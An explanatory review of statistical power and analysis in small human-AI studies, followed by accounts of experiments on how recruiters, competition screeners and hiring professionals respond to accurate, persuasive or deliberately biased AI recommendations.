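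Correcting for multiple comparisons sharply reduces the power of a small study. With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 falls from 47 per cent at a threshold of 0.05 to about 7 per cent at 0.0012. It is usually better to choose one or two main measures in advance and treat the rest as sources of ideas.

### Fifteen similarity scores from six people

Drosos and colleagues compared how similar the shortlists were with and without provocations, using a test that treats the 15 similarity scores from each group of six as independent. The scores are not independent, because each person's list appears in five of them.

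A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling people instead of scores. For the charity task, it would work like this:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair among the 12 participants, including pairs from different groups. There are 66 pairs.
2. Find the difference in typical similarity between the two actual groups.
3. Ignore the real conditions and divide the same 12 people into two groups of six in every possible way. There are 924 ways.
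4. Recalculate the difference for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If 185 of the 924 divisions produced such a difference, p would be 0.20. All of a participant's similarity scores move with them into each new group, so the test doesn't count one person with an unusual list as several. The test assumes that every division was equally likely. If the researchers balanced the groups for experience, the shuffling should preserve that balance.

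Treating overlapping scores as independent usually makes p too small, so the right test would probably not have found a significant result either. The results from the two tasks pointed in the same direction, and researchers could combine them by shuffling people within each task.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026) used this kind of test in an experiment on AI help for teams making creative decisions. Teams that had AI during the early search for ideas differed in creativity from teams that had it only for later selection (p = 0.021) and from teams without AI (p = 0.002). Researchers should shuffle the same units they assigned to conditions, such as whole teams if they assigned whole teams.

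The action counts in the provocation study raise a similar issue. Drosos and colleagues used a chi-square test, which treats the 307 actions as independent events, but 24 people produced them. One person who clicks a lot could account for 30 of them. Comparing one total per person would be safer.

### Thousands of decisions by a few hundred people

Larger experiments can also have less evidence than they appear to. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, collected 3,002 decisions from 228 people who screened entries for a health competition. One person's decisions resemble each other because some people are lenient and others are strict. Statisticians call this clustering, and they estimate its cost with the design effect:

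design effect = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation describes how much more alike two decisions are when the same person makes them. The 228 people made 3,002 decisions, an average of 13.2 each. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 12.2 × 0.1 = 2.2, and the 3,002 decisions give about as much information as 1,350 independent ones.

| Assumed correlation | Independent decisions that 3,002 are worth |
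|---|---|
| 0 | 3,002 |
| 0.1 | about 1,350 |
| 0.3 | about 650 |
| 1 | 228 |

Each extra decision from the same person adds less information than the one before. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, those decisions can never provide more information than 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 independent decisions, however many the person makes.

The formula applies directly when each person works in one condition. In this experiment, each person worked in two of the three, so much of the difference between lenient and strict screeners cancels out, and the figures above are only an illustration. Lane and colleagues repeated their analysis adjusting for each screener's leniency, and the effects of AI changed little. But they treated all 3,002 decisions as independent in an overall test of the three conditions. The differences they found would still hold after division by 2.2, but a weaker result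 might not.

The number of entries also limits what a study can show. All 3,002 decisions concerned the same 48 entries. AI advice may be persuasive for one entry and useless for another, and recruiting more screeners doesn't show how it would work on entries nobody in the study saw. If the effect of the advice varies between entries with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average effect estimated from 48 entries has a standard error of at least 15 ÷ √48 = 2.2 points, however many people take part.

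For narrower questions, there are far fewer entries. The AI recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries, failing 11 on factual criteria, and failing 17 on matters of opinion. A conclusion about how people respond to factual rejections therefore depends on 11 entries, and by the same calculation the standard error can't fall below 4.5 points.

The provocation study used one list of charities and one list of films, each with five initial cards. Even with a thousand participants, it could not have shown whether provocations work on other lists, or whether these ten cards were unusually good or bad.

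### How many participants do researchers usually have?

A study with 24 people is fairly typical of human-computer interaction research. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined the 2014 papers from CHI, the field's main conference. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70 per cent of studies had fewer than 30 participants. In-person between-subjects experiments averaged 26 participants.

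More recent papers have larger samples. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used a language model to extract statistics from CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023. Among the 359 papers with usable effect sizes from between-subjects comparisons, the median sample was 50. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because this one included online studies and left out papers without usable effect sizes.

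Ortloff and colleagues also estimated what counts as a small, medium or large effect in the field: 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09. By that standard, the 0.45 in the provocation study is a medium effect, and a study with two groups of 25 would detect it only about a third of the time. These benchmarks may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects (r = −0.29). The winner's curse would produce this pattern if researchers and journals favoured significant results. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used a power analysis.

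Security research has the same weakness. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) generously assumed that each study had used all its participants for a single comparison. Even so, almost none had 80 per cent power to detect a small effect.

No particular number of participants makes a study valid. Caine calls the belief in such a number the "threshold myth", because each additional participant adds information, though less than the one before. Thirty per group is a popular target, but *Meaningful Associations Redux* (2025) points out that it gives a power of only 0.48 for an effect of 0.5. Caine also warns reviewers against rejecting papers just because a sample feels too small. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the particular claim it has to support.

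### What twelve people are enough for

A study can support some claims with very few people. One participant noticed, because of a provocation, that they had been assuming larger grants do more good. That case is enough to show that a provocation can have this effect. A critic could doubt the participant's account, but not because there was only one participant.

Twelve people are also a reasonable number for discovering common reactions. If 20 per cent of users have a certain reaction, the chance that at least one of 12 will have it is 1 − 0.8¹² = 93 per cent. For a reaction found in 5 per cent of users, the chance falls to 46 per cent. Qualitative researchers often keep recruiting until further participants add nothing new, a point called saturation. Caine notes that nobody can predict when saturation will occur and that it is hard to prove afterwards.

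Conversations can also suggest mechanisms that an average would hide. In the film task, two people drew different lessons from the provocation about critics' scores. If half of all users gave the scores more weight and half gave them less, the average change could be zero even though everyone had thought about the question. A researcher with only the averages would conclude that the provocation had no effect.

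The same twelve people can't show how common a reaction is. If three of them report it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. That calculation also assumes a random sample of users, but these participants had volunteered for technology studies.

It is equally hard to show that a reaction occurs only with provocations. Even if none of the 12 people in the comparison group had a certain kind of doubt, as many as 22 per cent of similar people might have it without provocations. Measuring how much provocations raise critical thinking on average would require a larger experiment.

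### Getting more from the next experiment

Preregistration takes very little effort. Researchers publish their main measure, sample size and analysis before collecting data, so readers can tell a planned test from the best of 42 tests. This doesn't increase power, but it helps readers interpret a significant result and makes it harder for researchers to leave out a disappointing one. Lane and colleagues preregistered their experiment.

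A baseline measure increases power because it lets researchers account for differences between people that existed before the experiment. If people's baseline scores correlate at 0.6 with their final scores, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, falling from 78 per group to about 50. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI system for changing behaviour (unrelated to Bloom's taxonomy), had 54 participants. It had 80 per cent power to detect changes of 0.39 from individuals' own starting points, but differences between conditions had to be 0.78 to be detected with the same power. In a study of provocations, the baseline could be a short shortlisting task without AI critiques. A questionnaire about critical thinking just before the session might itself make people more wary.

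To show that provocations make no useful difference, researchers need an equivalence test, because a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. They decide which effects would be too small to matter, say anything between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, and claim equivalence if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within that range. With 12 people per group, the interval extends about 0.7 in each direction, so the test would fail even if the groups had identical averages. If the true effect is zero, an 80 per cent chance of success would require about 69 people per group, or about 190 with a stricter range of −0.3 to 0.3.

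Few teams can run 190 long interviews per group, but several teams can share the work. Caine argues that small studies in particular need replication. Seven studies with 12 people per group would together have 84 per group, enough for 80 per cent power at an effect of 0.45. They would all have to use the same main measure and publish their results, whether significant or not. Preferably, they would also use different lists of candidates, so that the result didn't depend on one set of charities. If the teams published only significant results, the pooled estimate of a true effect of 0.45 would still be about 1.1, but would look far more trustworthy than any single study.

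## Does AI assistance make professional selectors less attentive or less accurate?

Three experiments compared selectors who had AI recommendations with selectors who had none. The recommendations did not clearly make selectors less accurate in any of the experiments, and selectors who had them did not spend noticeably less time on each application. But recruiters who had a good AI scored well below what that AI would have scored alone. When an AI gave written reasons, people followed its recommendations more often without choosing better.

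### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The earliest of the three experiments, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), predates language-model assistants. In it, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters through an online freelance platform, and all had at least a year of experience. They screened the applications one at a time, deciding whether to invite each person to an interview, and could invite as many people as they liked.

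Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's numeracy. He told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so he could score every decision against a real test result.

Recruiters worked in one of four randomly assigned conditions: no AI, an AI that was about 75 per cent accurate, one that was about 85 per cent accurate, or a benchmark that gave the correct answer. The 85 per cent AI was the best of the programs that about 400 software engineers had written for the same data in an earlier experiment, and the 75 per cent AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the other 32 applications, on which they received no feedback.

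The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each application showed a name and buttons that opened its sections, so the software could record how many sections a recruiter looked at and for how long. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

### Why a better AI might lead to worse decisions

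Dell'Acqua expected recruiters to do worse with the AI that was 85 per cent accurate than with the one that was 75 per cent accurate. He based this on a small mathematical model in which a recruiter decides, for each applicant, whether checking is worth the effort.

In the model, the AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and good applicants tend to get higher scores. A number a describes how informative the scores are. When a is 1 they are pure noise, and as a grows they come closer to the truth. If half of all applicants are good, the probability that a particular one is good is:

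P(good) = sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

Checking always reveals the truth, but it lowers the recruiter's utility by C, where a correct decision adds 1. So she checks only when P(good) is between C and 1 − C. Otherwise she is sure enough to go along with the AI.

Suppose C is 0.1 and an applicant scores 0.8. If a is 2, P(good) is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, so the selector checks and gets the right answer. If a is 3, P(good) is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. That is above 0.9, so she accepts the applicant unchecked and is wrong 6 times in 100. Her decision about this applicant is therefore less accurate with the better AI.

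Working this out for all applicants gives the following:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applicants the recruiter checks | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

The selector's accuracy falls as the AI improves, then recovers once the AI hardly needs checking. The drop is small with these numbers, but it grows if checking takes more effort.

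The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking never fails. Under this assumption, a recruiter can't do worse than the AI alone, because she departs from its advice only when she knows the truth. Distrusting the AI can only help, because a recruiter who underestimates it checks more often, and every check gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that in reality effort would improve accuracy without making it perfect, but argues that the same tension would remain.

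### What the recruiters did

The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
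| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua found no significant difference in accuracy between recruiters with the better AI and those with the worse one (p = 0.52). The worse AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the better one by 2.1. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 points in favour of the worse AI to 2 points in favour of the better one. The 3.1-point gain was significantly different from zero and the 2.1-point gain was not, but this doesn't show that one gain was larger than the other. Dell'Acqua nevertheless writes in the abstract that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, and *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where he works, calls the results "clear and striking".

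The evidence is stronger on the ten-point scale, which combines correctness with confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for experience and early accuracy). A right decision earns between 6 points (not confident at all) and 10 (extremely confident), while a wrong one earns between 5 (not confident) and 1 (extremely confident). Turning a wrong decision into a right one therefore adds at most 9 points, and one extra right decision in 100 raises the average by at most 0.09. The gap between the two AIs was 0.21. More than half of it must come from confidence, because recruiters with the worse AI were surer when they were right, less sure when they were wrong, or both. That would be a gain in metacognition, but it wouldn't benefit an employer who sees only the list of people to interview.

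Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the better AI more often lowered accuracy on this scale by about 1.1 points. This is largely the same result in another form, because he compares the same two groups and in effect divides the gap in their accuracy by the gap in how often they followed the AI. The estimate is valid only if the choice of AI affected accuracy solely through how often participants followed it, but the two AIs also gave different advice, which could have affected accuracy directly.

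The clearest difference was in the time recruiters spent on each application. Those with the worse AI spent 10 seconds longer than those without AI, who took about 20 seconds. Recruiters with the better AI were 1.4 seconds faster than those without AI, a difference well within what chance could produce, and they clicked about as often. So there is little sign that the better AI made recruiters less attentive.

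It's also unclear what recruiters with the worse AI did with the extra time. The number of clicks didn't differ significantly between the two AIs (p = 0.29), so they opened hardly any more of each application. They may have thought harder about the same information or puzzled over advice they didn't believe.

According to the abstract, recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. They may have done so during the practice rounds, but not during the main task, where their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

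### Recruiters who ignored good advice

Recruiters given the AI that was 85 per cent accurate made 74.4 per cent of their decisions correctly. They would have reached 85 per cent by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters given the near-perfect AI, which their instructions described as right in more than 99 per cent of cases, still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations and were nearly always wrong to do so.

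The averages are enough for a rough estimate of how people used the advice. Out of 100 applicants, the better AI was right about 85 and wrong about 15. Recruiters agreed with it on about 74 and made about 74 correct decisions. Only one split fits both figures, and the same calculation works for the worse AI:

| | 85% AI | 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that recruiters followed | 67 of 85 | 52 of 75 |
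| Wrong recommendations that recruiters followed | 7 of 15 | 1 of 25 |

With the better AI, recruiters made more mistakes by relying on it too little than by relying on it too much. They made about 18 mistakes by rejecting good advice and about 7 by accepting bad advice.

The second row does fit Dell'Acqua's theory, since recruiters accepted about half of the better AI's mistakes and almost none of the worse AI's. But catching 24 mistakes out of 25 is suspiciously good for people who got 28 decisions in 100 wrong without help. Perhaps the worse AI made its mistakes on applicants who are easy for people to judge. Recruiters also rejected nearly a third of the worse AI's good advice, which is why their final accuracy was hardly better than the AI's alone.

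The effort model can't produce this pattern because it assumes people reject advice only after a check that never fails. Real recruiters checked for 20 or 30 seconds and were often wrong afterwards. A sounder conclusion is that an AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how well people will do with it, since an AI that was ten points more accurate produced no measurable improvement in recruiters' decisions. Any advantage of the less accurate AI came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

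### Screening start-ups with GPT-4

Lane and colleagues tested whether written reasons change how people treat a language model's recommendations, in an experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the first round, screeners pass or fail each entry on five criteria. Staff regard three of these as factual, such as whether the venture has at least a prototype, and two as matters of opinion, such as whether the entry is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time.

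Most of the 228 participants were not professional selectors. The 72 experts were 20 MIT Solve staff members and 52 of its judges and affiliates. The other 156 participants were students and recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates. Everyone had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each entry.

Screeners saw no recommendation, a pass or fail verdict from GPT-4 on each criterion, or the same verdicts with written reasons. All screeners, including those who got no recommendation, could open an AI-written summary of the entry. The experiment therefore tests the effect of AI recommendations and reasons on people who may already have read an AI summary.

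GPT-4's recommendations were also strict by design. It estimated how likely each entry was to meet each criterion, and Lane and colleagues set the pass mark at 75 per cent, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries. GPT-4 passed 42 per cent of the entries, whereas people without recommendations passed 68 per cent. People who followed its advice therefore mostly became harsher. People shown bare recommendations passed 62 per cent of entries, and those also shown reasons passed 57 per cent.

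| GPT-4's verdict | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement with the verdict only | Agreement with verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Recommendations without reasons had a large effect on all three kinds of verdict. Adding reasons raised agreement further, by 12 points, only for rejections on matters of opinion. For factual rejections, the two AI conditions didn't differ significantly. A plausible explanation is that screeners can look up whether a prototype exists, but not whether GPT-4 is right that an entry isn't worth a reviewer's time.

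*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, says that screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations. This probably means 19 percentage points, because the rise from 54 to 73 per cent is 19 points, or 35 per cent in relative terms.

None of this shows that screeners paid less attention. Those with recommendations spent about as long on each entry as those without them, and average times differed by 2 seconds or less. But time is a weak measure of attention in this case, because the countdown gave everyone the same limit.

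### Better choices, but not because of the reasons

There is no ground truth for which ventures deserve to go through. Lane and colleagues collected ratings from MIT Solve judges, each of whom assessed six of the 48 entries for alignment, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. If screeners choose well, the entries they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they fail. These were the gaps:

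| Judges' rating | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

By this standard, AI recommendations helped. The gap was wider in both AI conditions on every rating, although the advantage on impact was only marginally significant when the AI gave reasons. Giving reasons for the recommendations made no reliable difference. Screeners did slightly worse with reasons on three ratings and slightly better on one, but these differences are about as large as their standard errors or smaller, even before correcting for clustering.

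The researchers' conclusion about giving reasons with AI recommendations has become more negative as they have revised their work. The conference paper reports that people who received recommendations, with or without reasons, outperformed those who received none, but that reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The newest version also finds that reasons substantially increased false negatives, which are entries that screeners rejected but experts would have passed.

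A different standard of quality may explain the change. The consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the newest version compares screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. A result that depends on which experts the researchers ask is less reliable than one that holds for both groups. By both standards, however, recommendations without reasons helped, and adding reasons brought no further benefit.

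False negatives are particularly harmful in a first round, because later judges never see the entries it eliminates. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry independently and discuss it if they disagree. This protects entries against one person's mistake, but gives less protection if both screeners have read the same persuasive reasons.

### Why reasons persuade without improving decisions

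Part of the explanation is that any improvement in accuracy was probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Reasons mattered only for rejections on matters of opinion, which made up about a third of the decisions. They raised agreement there by 12 points, which changes about 4 decisions in 100. If GPT-4 was right in about 60 per cent of these rejections, and its reasons were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, each extra agreement would add 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 correct decisions on average. Four would therefore add only 0.8 correct decisions per 100. If GPT-4 was right only half the time, there would be no gain.

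This can't explain the increase in false negatives, though. Those must have increased because the reasons led people to accept wrong rejections that they would otherwise have caught. The newest version of the study uses the term "productive override" for cases where a person spots a wrong recommendation and rejects it. According to Wright, the researchers found that reasons suppressed productive overrides because people relied on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

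Time pressure helps explain this. GPT-4 gave around 200 words of reasons per criterion. At 250 words a minute, a screener needs about 48 seconds to read the reasons for one criterion, which takes up nearly a third of the countdown and leaves less time for the entry itself.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found the same kind of substitution in another setting. Explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding about. Although participants liked the explanations and looked less at the plan, they accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident in their decisions.

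A language model can also write a fluent case for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. In the conference paper's study, screeners agreed with GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and when its verdicts on different criteria were consistent. Five consistent verdicts from one model are much weaker evidence than five from independent reviewers, because a single misreading of the application can affect all of the model's verdicts.

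People may be more alert when an AI gives them only a number instead of an explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's errors after reading a fluent explanation, but 37.5 per cent when they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers originally called this a "persuasion paradox", but in a revised version they dropped the phrase and reported that error-catching did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support they had tested (p = 0.055). The results are consistent with what happened at MIT Solve, but they are not conclusive.

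Lane and colleagues also looked for signs of scrutiny in screeners' mouse clicks. Their estimates don't support their conclusion that people who clicked more were more likely to override factual rejections that came with reasons. Overriding a rejection meant passing the entry, and among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked about 2.7 times as much were 11 points less likely to do so. Among screeners who saw no recommendations, the same difference in clicks went with a 39-point lower chance of passing such an entry. Failing an entry also took an extra click to select a criterion, which may partly explain why clicks and rejections went together.

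### Hiring teachers in Ghana

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) tested GPT-4 in real hiring at a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in deprived rural schools. The people studied did not readily defer to the model. Applicants write six short essays, and an evaluator grades each one from 1 to 5. Anyone with a total of at least 18 can attend an assessment day, where different assessors, who don't know how the essays were graded, decide who gets an offer.

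The researchers randomly divided 697 applications into three groups. In one group the evaluator's grades counted, in another GPT-4's did, and in the third an evaluator graded each essay, saw GPT-4's grade, and then gave a final grade.

The organisation eventually hired a higher share of applicants when GPT-4 decided alone than when evaluators decided alone. The difference was 11 percentage points, or 73 per cent, which implies a rise from about 15 to about 26 per cent. Evaluators who saw GPT-4's grades took slightly longer than those who didn't, but did not do significantly better. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, they overrode GPT-4 more than 80 per cent of the time.

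Timing may help explain the contrast with MIT Solve. The evaluators in Ghana had to commit to a grade before they saw the AI's, whereas the screeners at MIT Solve could see the recommendation from the start, and it is easier to go along with a verdict when you haven't yet given your own.

The hiring figures don't prove that GPT-4 was better than the evaluators at telling good applicants from bad ones. It gave higher grades on average, and the pass mark was fixed, so it would have sent more people to the assessment day. Across the whole experiment, 189 of the 247 people who attended received an offer. If about three quarters of attendees succeed, a more generous grader will produce more hires even if it chooses no better. More hires are still useful to an organisation that leaves places unfilled when too few applicants succeed, but lowering the pass mark might have achieved some of the same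 gain.

The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the evaluators, because they had less reason to be careful when they worked alone. They knew that GPT-4's grades would replace theirs for half of the applications they graded without assistance, whereas their final grades always counted when they had assistance.

The evaluators were paying attention to whether essays seemed AI-generated. Detection software classified about 45 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. Evaluators at first gave these essays much higher grades than the others, but they became more sceptical as they read more applications, and the gap halved. They were also about 25 per cent less likely to follow GPT-4's recommendation on an AI-generated essay. The grading criteria didn't mention AI use, so the evaluators were applying a criterion of their own. That criterion improves selection only if applicants who let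 AI write their essays turn out to be worse teachers.

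## Do people notice when the recommendations are biased?

At MIT Solve, nobody could be sure which of GPT-4's rejections a careful screener should have overruled. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately making some of the advice bad. Two large experiments did this with discriminatory recommendations. Members of the public mostly followed them in one experiment, while professionals in the other made little use of any recommendations, fair or discriminatory. Neither experiment provides much evidence that people recognised the bias and resisted it.

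### Planted errors and planted bias

The youth fund's officer can catch a planted error, such as an invented partner organisation, by opening one proposal. A planted bias is a pattern across proposals, so the officer can discover it only by comparing the recommended proposals with the rest and asking what the recommended ones have in common. For example, if the AI recommends proposals from cities and passes over equally good ones from the countryside, each recommendation is defensible because each city proposal is good enough to shortlist.

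Planted bias is useful when no candidate is objectively best, because the researcher only needs to know that location should make no difference. If officers without AI choose city and rural proposals equally often, and officers with the biased AI choose mostly city ones, the AI has influenced them in a way they should have resisted. But the test works only across many decisions. A single shortlist of two city proposals and one rural one isn't evidence of bias, since even a fair officer who has to choose three proposals must choose more of one kind.

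### Four good candidates for three places

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study racial bias in hiring. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

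Two of the five candidates were White, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was obviously unqualified, with a résumé the researchers had written for a different job. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to leave out exactly one of the four qualified ones, so the experiment measured which group that person came from.

The researchers indicated race through names and through membership of organisations such as a Black student union. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 other people rated them, and for each job the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. Eight of the 16 jobs were high-status (such as sales engineer) and eight were low-status (such as housekeeper).

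The AI recommendations were simulated. Participants saw a green tick beside candidates the AI recommended and a red cross beside the others. There were four versions:

- no recommendations
- neutral recommendations, with a tick for one White candidate and one from the other group
- moderate bias, which favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a simulation
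- severe bias, with ticks for both candidates from one group and neither from the other

Each participant did one trial with each version, so the amount of bias varied within participants. The other factors varied between participants: which group the researchers compared with White candidates, whether the jobs were high-status or low-status, which direction the bias took, and whether a test of unconscious associations came before or after the screening. The trial without AI always came first so that the recommendations couldn't influence it, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between that trial and the others. The neutral trial is a cleaner comparison because it and the two biased trials came in random order.

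### Where the 90 per cent comes from

The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and how often participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
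| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People chose fairly evenly without AI and with neutral recommendations. When the recommendations were biased, their choices shifted far in the direction of the bias. The researchers compared each kind of biased advice with neutral advice and with no advice, and 13 of these 16 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests.

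Wilson and colleagues say in their summary that people favoured the AI's preferred group "up to 90%" of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models used for workplace decisions, repeats the figure without explaining that it comes from severe bias in high-status jobs. With moderate bias, which is closer to that of real models, people favoured the AI's preferred group in 70 to 77 per cent of trials.

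In 90 per cent of trials, both favoured candidates and one candidate from the other group got interviews. In the remaining 10 per cent, it was the other way round. The figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the people chosen came from the favoured group, which could fill at most two of the three places. A favoured candidate's chance of an interview was (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 2 = 95 per cent, and a candidate from the other group had a 55 per cent chance, compared with about 75 per cent for each without AI. This is still severe discrimination between equally qualified people.

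Wilson and colleagues conclude that participants followed moderately biased advice very closely, because their selection rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. But similar overall rates don't prove that people agreed with the AI in each trial. If the AI favoured White candidates in 74 per cent of trials and people sided with it 90 per cent of the time, White candidates would get two places in 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 69 per cent of trials. The observed figure was 75 per cent, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that reliably from 69 per cent.

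### After an implicit association test

An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories by pressing keys. In this experiment, participants sorted faces or surnames by racial group and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status. If someone is faster when White faces and high-status words share a key, psychologists infer that the person associates the two. Some employers use these tests in unconscious bias training.

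Participants who took the five-minute test before screening résumés made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. The preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher for high-status jobs, and the preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower for low-status jobs. The overall pattern was significant (p = 0.006), but no individual comparison was significant.

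Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI, but the results don't establish this. The 13-point shift is an average over all trials, including those with neutral advice or none. The evidence that the test changed how people responded to the recommendations was weaker (p = 0.058). A shift away from stereotypes can also mean agreeing with the AI rather than resisting it, as it did when the AI favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs.

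People's scores on the test did not help predict their choices. The test may have worked simply by reminding people of race just before they chose. It may also have helped them guess what the study was about, although the instructions presented the test as one of speed and accuracy.

### People who called the advice poor

At the end of the study, participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good, fair or poor. Those who said "poor" had still been influenced. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without AI.

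Participants also rated how important the advice had been to their decisions. Those who said "not important" changed their choices by 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at spotting a familiar kind of bias. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which recommendations favoured German or Turkish candidates and people relied less on the advice when they noticed the bias.

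These results show that a low opinion of an AI doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence, but not that people saw the racial bias and followed it anyway. Each participant gave a single rating covering three sets of advice, which ranged from neutral to severely biased. Someone could have followed the advice early on, become suspicious in the last trial and then rated all of it poor. The questionnaire also didn't include a question about whether participants had noticed a racial pattern, and advice can seem poor for many other reasons. The analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment should test these findings before anyone relies on them.

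### Professionals who knew about the bias

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre told participants about the bias, so they did not have to detect it themselves. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking.

The applicants were 528 real members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan they would repay. The human resources professionals tried to pick the applicants who had done the most sums, and the bankers tried to pick those who would repay the most. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, using their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had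 done, and applicants earned extra money if someone chose them.

Participants worked in one of three conditions: no AI, a fair AI or a discriminatory AI. The researchers had trained both AIs on the applicants' actual results. The discriminatory AI used gender and nationality, which the fair one had no access to, and favoured men and Germans. Participants with the discriminatory AI read a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and answered questions to check that they had understood.

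### Did they follow the advice or ignore it?

The EU Policy Lab, the unit behind the study, has published two summaries that seem to disagree. *Fair decision-making* (2024) states that people "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that they were "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the AI was fair.

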